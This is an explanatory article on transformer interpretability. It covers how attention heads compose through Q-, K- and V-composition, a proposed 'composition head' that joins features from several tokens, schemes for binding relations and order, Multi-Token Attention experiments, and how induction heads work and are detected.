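# Composition heads in transformers: how attention joins features from several tokens, and how this differs from induction

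## How attention heads move information and feed one another

Attention heads carry information between positions in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models and many image models. A composition head is an attention head that brings features from several tokens, or several patches of an image, into one position, where the rest of the network can treat them as one thing. The name is informal and comes from a hypothesis about image models, though the vocabulary for stating that hypothesis comes mostly from research on language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the arithmetic of small transformers so that a person could follow what each head contributes. They acknowledge that much of the algebra already existed; their aim was to use it for reverse engineering. Later work has largely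 kept their terms.

### Positions and the residual stream

A transformer receives its input as tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. A vision transformer divides a picture into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. Every token has a position in the sequence or grid. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for experiments, the list has 768 entries.

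From then on each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The network consists of layers, and a typical layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons). Each of these components reads the stream and adds its output back. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$ as an exact sum:

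$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\text{emb}(t_i)$ is the vector for the token, $\text{pos}(i)$ is a vector for its position (some models handle position elsewhere), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ has added so far. Each component adds to what is already there without overwriting it, so it can cancel earlier material only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

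A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this word is a first name" or "this patch contains an edge". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the residual stream, where a larger component in that direction means more of the property. The stream can carry many features at once because their vectors are added together.

An MLP works at one position at a time. Each of its neurons measures the residual stream along one direction, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and adds a multiple of another direction to the stream. The MLP can therefore combine information that has already reached its position, but only attention can bring in information from other positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this division of labour. Before a model can treat "New" and "York"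 as one city, an attention head has to carry information about "New" to the position of "York".

### The arithmetic of one head

Let $q$ be the position that receives information and $k$ a position that might supply it. The head first computes a score for the pair:

$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}$$

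Finally the head adds a weighted sum to the stream at $q$:

$$h(x)_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Multiplying $x_q$ by $W_Q$ gives a short vector called the query, and multiplying $x_k$ by $W_K$ gives another called the key. The score is their dot product, which is large when query and key point the same way. This part of the head, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the product $W_O W_V$. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from the source position, and the output matrix $W_O$ places it in the stream at the destination. Together they form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies and in which directions it writes.

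If a head can attend to only two positions, and their scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then adds 88% of the first position's transformed vector and 12% of the second's. Raising one position's score lowers the other's weight.

In practice, models also divide the scores by a constant, and GPT-style language models only let a position attend to itself and earlier positions. Many recent models also use rotary position embeddings, which, as Kamath and colleagues point out, make the score depend on positional information that is absent from the residual stream. Where a head attends is still separate from what it moves. If we run an attention-only model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, setting aside a normalisation step.

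Each of the twelve heads in a GPT-2 small layer has only 64 dimensions, so its 768-by-768 matrix $W_{OV}$ can pass on at most 64 independent directions. Two heads can easily write to separate subspaces of the residual stream and never interact.

The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add, which makes the head a convenient unit of study. It is less clear whether the head is the model's natural unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the attention weights of a language model into smaller parts and reports that none of these parts is confined to one head. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the size of the weights in each head, and weight in several heads does not prove that those heads compute something together.

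### What one layer can do

Elhage and colleagues trained transformers without MLPs to see what attention can do on its own. If such a model has no attention layers either, it has only an embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns the current token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The product $W_U W_E$ is in effect a table of bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, in which "Obama" has a high score after "Barack".

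One attention layer adds a term for each head. If $t_k$ stands for the token at position $k$, the next-token scores at position $q$ are

$$W_U W_E\, t_q + \sum_h \sum_k A^h_{qk}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_k$$

Each head term involves an earlier token, the current token, and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, because other tokens may come between the earlier token and the current one. In "keep … in mind", for example, a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind". Most heads in their one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the score of the token they attended to. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied in this way.

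A head that implements skip-trigrams can promote wrong phrases along with the right ones, because it matches the earlier token with the current token and with the next token separately, not all three jointly. Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no access to the current token, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

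Describing a one-layer model as bigrams plus skip-trigrams is an approximation, because the softmax makes tokens compete for attention and so can make one token's effect depend on another. Suppose a sequence opens with "red" or "blue", followed by "up" or "down", and the right answer is "yes" for red-up and blue-down and "no" otherwise. Adding separate contributions from the two tokens cannot produce this, because the scores for the two "yes" cases would have the same sum as the scores for the two "no" cases, while the task needs one sum to be positive and the other negative. Two heads in a single layer can produce it. One head gives "blue" a very high attention score and writes nothing when it attends there. If "blue" is absent, the head attends to the other token and writes "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The second head works the same way, but with "red" in place of "blue" and the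 answers reversed.

Adhikari (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, 2025) trained tiny models on a related puzzle. Each input names two people and then repeats one of them, and the model must output the other. A one-layer model with one head split its guess evenly between the two names, but with two heads it solved the task perfectly. One head roughly added the two names together, and the other added the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name cancelled out. Adhikari presents the task as one that skip-trigrams can't solve. That seems too strong for this fixed template, because a model with access to position could raise the scores of the names in the two opening slots and lower the score of the name in the repeat slot, using only addition.

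Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proves that a one-layer softmax transformer below a certain size cannot perform function composition, whatever its weights and even with unlimited numerical precision. In this task, the input describes two functions and the model must apply one to the result of the other. *Attention with Markov* reports a related limit in experiments on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Transformers with two or more layers consistently developed an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, but single-layer models could not form one.

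### How a later head uses an earlier one

What the second layer adds is that its heads no longer work on bare tokens. By then the stream at each position is $x_i = e_i + a_i$, where $e_i$ comes from the token itself and $a_i$ is what earlier heads brought in from elsewhere. Putting this into the score of a second-layer head gives four terms:

$$s_{qk} = e_q^\top W_{QK} e_k + a_q^\top W_{QK} e_k + e_q^\top W_{QK} a_k + a_q^\top W_{QK} a_k$$

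The term $e_q^\top W_{QK} e_k$ compares two tokens, as in a one-layer model. The other terms let tokens at positions other than $q$ and $k$ affect the score. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of head composition by where the earlier head's output enters the later head.

In **Q-composition**, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, through $a_q$. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". At "to", heads called S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and write into the queries of later heads, called Name Movers. This reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy her name to the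 output.

In **K-composition**, the earlier head's output enters the later head's key, through $a_k$. A previous-token head attends to the token just before each position and copies that token's identity into the current position, so the position of "Potter" in "Harry Potter" carries a record of "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a later head can match its query against that record and attend to "Potter", although the two tokens have nothing in common by themselves. Induction heads depend on this arrangement.

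In **V-composition**, the earlier head's output enters the later head's value, so the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved. If both heads attend to the previous token, information travels two positions, for example from position 5 to 6 and then to 7. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that V-composition may make the second kind unnecessary.

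V-composition has a tidy form because both steps only move information. With the attention weights held fixed, the chain contributes

$$\sum_j (A_2 A_1)_{qj}\; W_{OV_2} W_{OV_1}\, e_j$$

This is the formula for an ordinary head whose attention pattern is $A_2 A_1$ and whose OV matrix is $W_{OV_2} W_{OV_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. It has no weights of its own. A model can have many virtual heads, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

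Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a product like this, because the earlier head's output enters the score, inside the softmax, and changes the weights $A_2$. The later head then attends somewhere it would not have attended otherwise. An attention map alone can therefore mislead, because it shows where a head attends but not which earlier head made the match possible.

### Which connections a model uses

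Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean the part of a model's network of components and connections that is responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for the sentences about Mary and John contains 26 heads.

Researchers find circuits with two kinds of intervention, ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a head is passing on a name but remove which name it is. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input, to test what that activation causes. Wang and colleagues also developed a narrower version, path patching, which replaces activations only along chosen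 connections. When they patched only the paths from earlier heads into the Name Movers' queries, they found four heads, the S-Inhibition Heads, whose replacement lowered the model's preference for the right name. This result gives causal evidence, in addition to the attention maps, that the example above is Q-composition.

Small models differ in which kinds of composition they rely on. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found mainly K-composition with a previous-token head. When they removed the effect of the virtual heads while keeping all attention patterns frozen, the model's predictions barely got worse. They later corrected a software error behind one diagram, and the new version showed more composition than they had reported, including two induction heads that drew on another head that attended to the last several tokens.

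Adhikari found a different mix of composition types in a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on the name puzzle. Subtracting the earlier head's output from the later head's query input cut accuracy by about 100%. Subtracting it from the value input cut accuracy by about 93%, and from the key input by about 27%. In the abstract, Adhikari credits "query-key interactions", though the values mattered far more than the keys. Near-zero accuracy is worse than guessing, which suggests that the subtraction both removed information and pushed the model towards wrong answers.

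Using only the weights of seven larger language models, Wang scored every pair of heads by how closely the directions one head writes line up with those a later head reads. Between 70% and 89% of the pairs scored far from chance, some strongly aligned and others less aligned than random matrices would be. These figures describe the connections the weights permit, and a model may use few of them on a given sentence.

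Attention heads are also only part of the computation. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did well on the Mary and John sentences, except without the first-layer MLP. When they removed all the later MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task.

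## What a composition head is and how it joins several tokens

The name "composition head" comes from Ethan Goldfarb's *Composition circuits in vision transformers hypothesis*, a short post that was on the online forum LessWrong by 30 January 2025. Goldfarb proposed that vision transformers contain pairs of heads that work like the previous-token head and the induction head in language models. He called such a pair a composition circuit and its later head a composition head, by analogy with the induction head.

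In Goldfarb's proposal, an early "modular attention head" attends to the patches around a given patch. A composition head in a later layer then moves the relevant features of those patches to the patch in the middle. For a patch at grid position $(x, y)$, the neighbourhood runs from $(x-1, y-1)$ to $(x+1, y+1)$, so the centre would receive information from eight other patches. In his example, a photograph of a grasshopper, patches near the insect's head might carry features such as "green, with a long diagonal", "white background" or "green, with a sideways U". Once one patch holds all these features, an MLP could recognise the combination as a grasshopper.

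Goldfarb wrote that early layers of vision transformers contain heads that attend to nearby patches, but that nobody had shown that these heads do this job. He also said he had not looked for the composition head. He had printed one network's attention maps, which shift from local to global attention in later layers, and he called that pattern necessary but not sufficient for his hypothesis.

His main argument starts from a vision transformer's input and output. The network first applies a set of small filters to each patch, so its first vectors record little more than edges, corners and colours. By the last layer, its output can support a description such as "a dog running on a hill in the sun". Something in between has to combine the patches, but it need not be a specialised pair of heads, because dozens of heads could each contribute a little over many layers.

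The post also does not make clear how the two heads' roles differ. A head writes something from every position it attends to, so a modular head that attends to eight neighbours has already written something about them at the centre. If it writes their visual features, the composition head is not needed to move them. The proposal makes more sense if the modular head only records which patches are nearby and the composition head uses that record, through Q-composition, to fetch their features. Goldfarb's account of the grasshopper fits this reading, although he does not state it explicitly.

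### What the term does not mean

"Composition head" is not a standard term, and it is easy to confuse with several better-established ones.

Head composition is a link between two heads. Joining two tokens does not require this link, because one head followed by an MLP can do it. Two heads linked by V-composition may also pass along only one token's information, without joining it to another's.

Compositional generalization is a property of behaviour, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, someone who knows "jump" and "twice" can obey "jump twice" on first hearing it. A head that joins tokens might contribute to this ability, but it might equally well handle only phrases the model has memorised.

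Some architectures combine attention weights across heads. *Multi-Token Attention* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one design in which a head's new weights are a learned mixture of its own and a neighbour's, $A^1_{\text{new}} = w_{11}A^1 + w_{12}A^2$. The designers built this mixing into the network's equations, whereas a composition head, if such heads exist, is an ordinary head that acquired its role in training.

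### A working definition

Goldfarb's description is specific to images and gives no test for deciding whether a head qualifies. The working definition used here is broader than his and has three conditions, each of which an experiment can check:

1. The head brings in features from at least two positions. The receiving position may count as one of them, since its own features are already in its residual stream.
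2. The features arrive at one position.
3. Later computation depends on them jointly, so that their effect together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

The last condition can be written as a formula. Let $F$ be some later quantity, such as the activation of a neuron. Write $F(1,1)$ for its value when both features arrive, $F(1,0)$ and $F(0,1)$ for its values when only one does, and $F(0,0)$ for its value when neither does. The interaction is

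$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

If later computation merely adds the two features' effects, $I$ is zero.

Suppose a head averages over a paragraph about banking and raises the scores of financial words. It gathers information from many positions into one, but if each word separately adds a small amount to the output, the head fails the third condition. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads are a less clear case because they appear to meet the first two conditions, but the attention pattern doesn't show whether later components use the mixture jointly.

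Almost every nonlinear step in a transformer, including the normalisation between layers, produces some interaction, so $I$ is rarely exactly zero, and a researcher has to compare its size with that of the separate effects. The definition also classifies what a head does on particular inputs, given the components that read from it. A previous-token head may act as a composition head on "New York" and do something else in the next sentence.

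### Gathering and combining

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights of 0.5 each. One token carries feature A and the other carries feature B, both at strength 1, and the OV circuit copies both features unchanged. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the amounts of A and B that arrive, the head writes

$$a = 0.5, \qquad b = 0.5$$

This sum only puts the two features at the same position. Nothing there represents "A and B together" yet, and the amount of A would be the same if B were missing.

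A neuron in the next MLP can supply the missing interaction. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 0.5)$ gives 0.5 when both features arrive. It gives $\text{ReLU}(0.5 - 0.5) = 0$ when only one arrives and $\text{ReLU}(-0.5) = 0$ when neither does. The interaction $I$ is therefore 0.5. The neuron represents a conjunctive feature, which is active only when several other features are present together.

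A single neuron of this kind makes mistakes, though. If both tokens carry A and neither carries B, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the neuron gives 0.5 again. Changing its weights or its threshold does not help. The point $(0.5, 0.5)$ lies halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so any weighted sum that exceeds a threshold at the midpoint also exceeds it at one of the ends. Two neurons are enough to solve the problem, because for non-negative amounts $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$ equals the smaller of $a$ and $b$:

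| What the two tokens carry | $a$ | $b$ | One neuron: $\text{ReLU}(a+b-0.5)$ | Two neurons: $\text{ReLU}(a)-\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A on one token | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B on one token | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A on one, B on the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A on both tokens | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B on both tokens | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B on the same token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

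No arrangement of neurons can distinguish the last row from the row for "A on one, B on the other", because the head writes the same numbers in both cases.

The single neuron's output also depends on the attention weights. If the head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, A and B arrive at 0.25 each. Their sum of 0.5 reaches the threshold but doesn't exceed it, so the neuron stays at zero. Normalisation between the head and the MLP can make up for some of this dilution, but it also rescales everything else at that position.

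So the head gathers the features, and an MLP usually forms the conjunction. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) reports this pattern in a video transformer. Attention can sometimes form conjunctions too, because it has nonlinear steps. Two heads in one layer can compute a conjunction through competition in the softmax, as in the red-up and blue-down puzzle. A later head can also use gathered features jointly in its query. If two features raise its score for a position by $a$ and $b$, the softmax exponentiates the sum. Since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, their effects multiply before the weights are scaled to add up to one.

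### Keeping track of order

A houseboat is a boat and a boathouse is a building. Suppose a model splits both words into "house" and "boat", and a head at a later position attends to the two pieces equally. With $x$ for the vector of "house" and $y$ for that of "boat", the head writes

$$0.5\, W_{OV}\, x + 0.5\, W_{OV}\, y$$

for both words, because addition does not depend on order. The same problem affects Goldfarb's neighbourhood of patches. If one head averages the eight neighbours equally, shuffling them leaves the result unchanged, although a shuffled grasshopper is no longer a grasshopper.

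Adding a position vector to each token does not cure this. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two positions,

$$W_{OV}(x + p_1) + W_{OV}(y + p_2) = W_{OV}(y + p_1) + W_{OV}(x + p_2)$$

The sum contains both words and both positions, but not which word was in which position. To preserve that information, an earlier MLP would have to create features such as "house, in first place" before the head runs.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, surveyed ways in which a network could store such relations. One family of methods, additive matrix binding, gives each role its own matrix. The ordered pair $(x, y)$ becomes

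$$r = Ax + By$$

and swapping $x$ and $y$ now generally changes $r$. To find out whether feature $v_i$ was in the first place, a later component takes the dot product of $r$ with $Av_i$, and for the second place it uses $Bv_i$. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, these directions are nearly perpendicular and interfere little. The reading becomes noisier as the list gets longer, because the same space has to hold more features.

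Transformers can do something similar when the receiving token is one of the pair. Its own vector arrives through the residual stream, and only the other vector passes through the head. At "boat" in "houseboat" the stream contains $y + W_{OV}x$, and at "house" in "boathouse" it contains $x + W_{OV}y$. This is additive matrix binding in which one matrix leaves its vector unchanged. It works only if $W_{OV}$ moves features to new directions. A head that copied "house" into the same directions that the token "house" uses would produce the same sum for both words.

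Separate heads can also join information from several tokens by writing to separate subspaces. One head fetches the first piece, another fetches the second, and their outputs add up to $W^1_{OV}\,x + W^2_{OV}\,y$. In GPT-2 small, fully separate subspaces for the twelve heads of one layer would fill the whole residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the subspaces need not be fully separate, since nearly perpendicular directions can overlap in one space with some noise. They also note that attention differs from textbook matrix binding in that a head's matrix passes on relatively few directions, the network applies nonlinear functions along the way, and the matrices of different heads are not necessarily far apart.

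A network can encode the order of two tokens without separate directions if a head gives them unequal weights. The head might write $0.7\,W_{OV}\,x + 0.3\,W_{OV}\,y$ when "house" comes first and reverse the weights when "boat" does. A later neuron can recover the order by subtracting one amount from the other. *Order by Scale* (2025) presents evidence that a transformer without MLPs, trained in a controlled setting, encoded ordered relations by relative magnitude rather than by the different directions that additive matrix binding predicts. This was a toy model, and tests on large language models remain future work.

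Encoding order by magnitude can fail because magnitude usually also expresses how strongly a feature is present. If "house" comes first but is present at strength 0.4 instead of 1, it arrives as $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$. This is less than the 0.3 from "boat", so the neuron gets the order wrong. The method is reliable only if the strengths stay within a narrow range or the network corrects for them, which is easier in a small controlled task than in ordinary text.

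### Other ways to store a relation

Additive matrix binding extends to nested structures. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ mark the left and right parts of a phrase, the phrase "houseboat owner" becomes

$$M_1(M_1 x + M_2 y) + M_2 z = M_1M_1 x + M_1M_2 y + M_2 z$$

where $z$ stands for "owner". Each word has its own product of matrices, which records its place in the tree. Wattenberg and Viégas did not find this exact scheme in earlier literature, and they suggest looking for it in real networks, since attention heads can focus on grammatically related words.

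Other schemes leave the related features at separate positions. In a pointer scheme, the stream at one token stores the position of another token instead of its content. In an identifier scheme, two tokens carry similar vectors in some subspace, which marks them as belonging together. Wattenberg and Viégas also describe earlier work showing that in BERT, a language model from 2018, the differences between token vectors reflect grammatical relations. After a fixed linear transformation $M$, the squared distance $\lVert Mt_i - Mt_j \rVert^2$ between two words approximately equals the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree. Evidence that a model binds a colour to an object therefore doesn't show that it has a composition head, because the model can represent that two things belong together without bringing their features to one position.

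Older proposals bind vectors by multiplying them. The outer product $xy^\top$ is a table that contains every number in $x$ times every number in $y$. Each entry depends on both vectors, so the table is conjunctive from the start, and it also keeps order, because $xy^\top$ and $yx^\top$ generally differ. Anyone who knows $y$ can recover $x$ up to a scaling factor:

$$(xy^\top)\,y = \lVert y \rVert^2\, x$$

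Two vectors of 768 numbers produce a table of 589,824 numbers, so most methods of this kind compress the table back to the original length and accept some error. A related scheme for vectors of zeros and ones shuffles the second vector and adds it to the first, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, but it needs extremely long vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas consider these multiplicative schemes a less natural fit for transformers than additive binding, and they describe the evidence from trained networks as mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had largely negative results, while some work on older recurrent networks found signs of such structure.

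The choice of scheme affects which features researchers find in a network. They often search with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few, ideally interpretable, features. Wattenberg and Viégas consider representations of the form $x + Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ each draw on the same $m$ features. A good sparse autoencoder would find $2m$ features, because "house" in the current token and "house" in the previous token lie in different directions. They call such duplicates echo features. Under outer-product binding, the number of possible features grows to $m^2$, and many pairs would be too rare to detect. In their example, the concepts "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to find, while the combination "inspiring architecture" is not. They use the term "dark matter" for the features that such searches miss.

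Echo features could also mislead someone trying to control a model. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token, so that one direction, $v$, represents toxic content in the current token and another, $Av$, represents it in the previous token. If a classifier is trained only on the last word of each prompt, and that word is harmless, it may learn to detect toxicity from $Av$ alone. The classifier could predict well, but subtracting $Av$ from every position would leave $v$ untouched, so the model might still produce toxic text. Wattenberg and Viégas present these arguments as conjecture based on idealised cases.

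*Order by Scale* complicates their prediction. If a network marks order by magnitude, "house" has the same direction in either position, so no echo appears. The sparse autoencoder would find the right feature, but a researcher who recorded only whether it was active would lose the order.

### What a single head cannot take into account

Elhage and colleagues sum up the error with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by comparing a head's effect to a function of three tokens that splits into two factors:

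$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

Here $a$ is the earlier token ("keep"), $b$ is the current token ("in" or "at"), and $c$ is a possible next token ("mind" or "bay"). With the rest of the sequence fixed, $f_1$ is the attention from $b$ to $a$, and $f_2$ is how much the OV circuit raises the score of $c$.

Suppose the head attends to "keep" with weight 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and its OV circuit adds 2 to "mind" and 1 to "bay". After "in", the head adds 1.6 to "mind" and 0.8 to "bay". After "at", it adds 1.2 to "mind" and 0.6 to "bay", so it boosts the wrong word more. The ratio between the two boosts is the same after "in" and "at", whatever the numbers are. The direct path from the current token to the output can raise "bay" after "at", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier.

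Two heads can avoid the error if one attends to "keep" only from "in" and promotes "mind", while the other attends to it only from "at" and promotes "bay". Gathering and combining is an alternative that doesn't need a head for each phrase. One head copies "keep" to the current position, where one neuron responds to "keep" with "in" and promotes "mind", and another responds to "keep" with "at" and promotes "bay". Elhage and colleagues often saw the error in one-layer models without MLPs, and they think accepting it is probably still a good trade for such a model. They did not establish how far it persists in larger models.

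A head also cannot directly find a place where two things occur together, because each score compares one query with one key. Golovneva and colleagues give the example of finding the sentence that mentions both "Alice" and "rabbit". One head can find every "Alice" and another every "rabbit", but standard attention has no step that compares their attention maps to find the sentence where both have high weights. An ordinary transformer has to put both words into a single query vector first, which is a job for a composition head.

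Their alternative, Multi-Token Attention, combines scores across nearby positions before the softmax. Leaving out the masking of future tokens, the score for query position $i$ and key position $j$ becomes

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \sum_{i'} \sum_{j'} \theta_{i'j'}\; s_{i-i',\,j-j'}$$

where the learned weights $\theta$ cover a small window of recent queries and neighbouring keys. If "Alice" and "rabbit" in a question both match words in the same stretch of text, their scores add up there, and the softmax turns the added scores into a multiplied effect. Each head learns its own $\theta$. The design also includes the mixing of attention weights between heads, and a normalisation step.

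Golovneva and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle that requires this ability. The input contains up to 50 blocks of five or eight random letters, followed by two question letters. The model has to find the one block that contains both letters, in any order, and output the whole block, its first letter or its last letter, depending on the version of the task. For the question "pb", the answer might be the block "bjtpq". The researchers trained small four-layer models on a million such sequences, three times for each version. Models with Multi-Token Attention had an average error of at most 0.1%, while ordinary transformers averaged from 1.3% to 58.4%, depending on the version.

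A standard transformer can represent a solution to this task, presumably by gathering letters in its early layers, but training does not find it reliably. In one version with eight-letter blocks, the standard transformer had an average error of 31.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 50.3 points. Since an error rate cannot fall below zero, two runs must have nearly solved the task while the third failed on most sequences, for example with errors of 2%, 2% and 89%. Golovneva and colleagues take the standard transformer's poor results as evidence of an inherent limitation of standard attention, which seems a stronger conclusion than their figures support.

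They also trained language models with 880 million parameters on 105 billion tokens of text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, fell from 11.25 for the ordinary transformer to 11.09 with Multi-Token Attention. Little of that gain seems to come from combining neighbouring queries and keys, since versions without mixing between heads scored between 11.23 and 11.31, even with the extra normalisation.

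The difference was larger when the models had to retrieve specific facts from a long text. Golovneva and colleagues hid six statements such as "The magic number of San Francisco is 8" in about 2,000 tokens of other text. The ordinary transformer retrieved 44.7% of the numbers, and the full Multi-Token Attention model retrieved 63.0%. A version without the normalisation step retrieved 77.4%, although it was slightly worse at ordinary prediction. In one head, the learned weights $\theta$ formed a diagonal, which raises attention where a run of query tokens matches a run of keys. This head attended most strongly to the statement about the city in the query.

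## How an induction head works and where it differs

Goldfarb modelled the composition head on the induction head, which researchers understand far better. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism from the weights of a small attention-only model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then developed a test that also finds induction heads in larger models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

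### One prediction, step by step

Both groups used the opening of the first Harry Potter novel as a sample text. The tokenizer splits the family name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose these tokens are at positions 5, 6 and 7, and another "D" appears at position 40. Many words begin with "D", so the current token alone is a poor guide to the next one. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

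1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5 and writes "preceded by D" into the residual stream. It does the same everywhere, so position 7 receives "preceded by urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 40 forms its query from "D". Its key at position 6 comes from the record "preceded by D". The two match, so the head attends to position 6.
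3. The head's OV circuit copies the identity of "urs" to position 40, in directions that raise the score of "urs" as the next token.

The match in step 2 is K-composition, because the previous-token head's output enters the induction head's key. That output is $a_6 = W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_D$, so the part of the score that produces the match is

$$e_D^\top\, W_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_D$$

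For the circuit to work with any pair of tokens, the product $W_{QK} W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$ must give a high score when the tokens on its two sides match and a low score when they differ. The identity of "urs" doesn't affect this score and matters only afterwards, when the OV circuit copies it. The head can therefore continue a pattern that never occurred in the training data.

Adam Scherlis reports, in a Redwood Research replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, that the previous-token head copied token identities into a new subspace and the induction head's QK matrix mapped them back. The separate subspace means position 6 can hold both "urs" and "preceded by D" and keep them distinct. A model needs the same separation to tell "houseboat" from "boathouse".

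If the text continues with "urs" at position 41, the induction head matches it to the record at position 7 and makes "ley" a more likely next token. It can reproduce a whole repeated passage this way. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

The "D" at position 5 is easy to overlook in this circuit because the induction head doesn't attend to it, and methods that measure importance by gradients may miss it too. Elhage and colleagues point out that when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change to that position's key hardly alters the attention weights. The gradient is then small, even though the match depended entirely on the record of "D".

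### A second route, through positions

Another version of the circuit uses Q-composition. Its first-layer head is a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. At position 40 it attends to the "D" at position 5 and copies the vector that encodes that position. The induction head converts "position 5" into a query for position 6, attends to it and copies "urs". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares the two versions.

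The head in the first layer now supplies a location, and the induction head shifts it forward by one position. This mechanism is an example of the pointer scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, and it works only if the residual stream contains position vectors. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of it in GPT-2, which adds such vectors, but their own models handle position differently and so could not use it.

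Both routes produce the same attention from position 40 to position 6, so an attention map can't distinguish them. Ji-An and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a random sequence twice and found several heads with a strong induction pattern. In the strongest, head 1 of layer 5, scores before the softmax were higher for tokens within two places of the earlier occurrence than for tokens four or more places away, and higher for later neighbours than for earlier ones. Ji-An and colleagues compare this with human memory, since people who recall a list of words tend to move from one word to a neighbour in the list, most often the following one.

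### Recognising the head by its behaviour

The original definition of an induction head was loose, and reading the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore chose a behavioural definition. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must do two things:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token or of the last few tokens.
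- **Copying:** its output raises the score of the token it attends to.

In ordinary text, a head might promote "Obama" after "Barack" because the pair is common in the training data. Repeating a sequence of random tokens rules out this explanation, because the first pass is unpredictable and only the repetition helps predict the second.

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated them four times after a start marker. The score is the average share of attention that goes to the tokens an induction head would attend to. To measure copying, they used another 25 random tokens and converted the head's output directly into next-token scores, skipping all later layers. They then measured how much of the increase in these scores went to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1.

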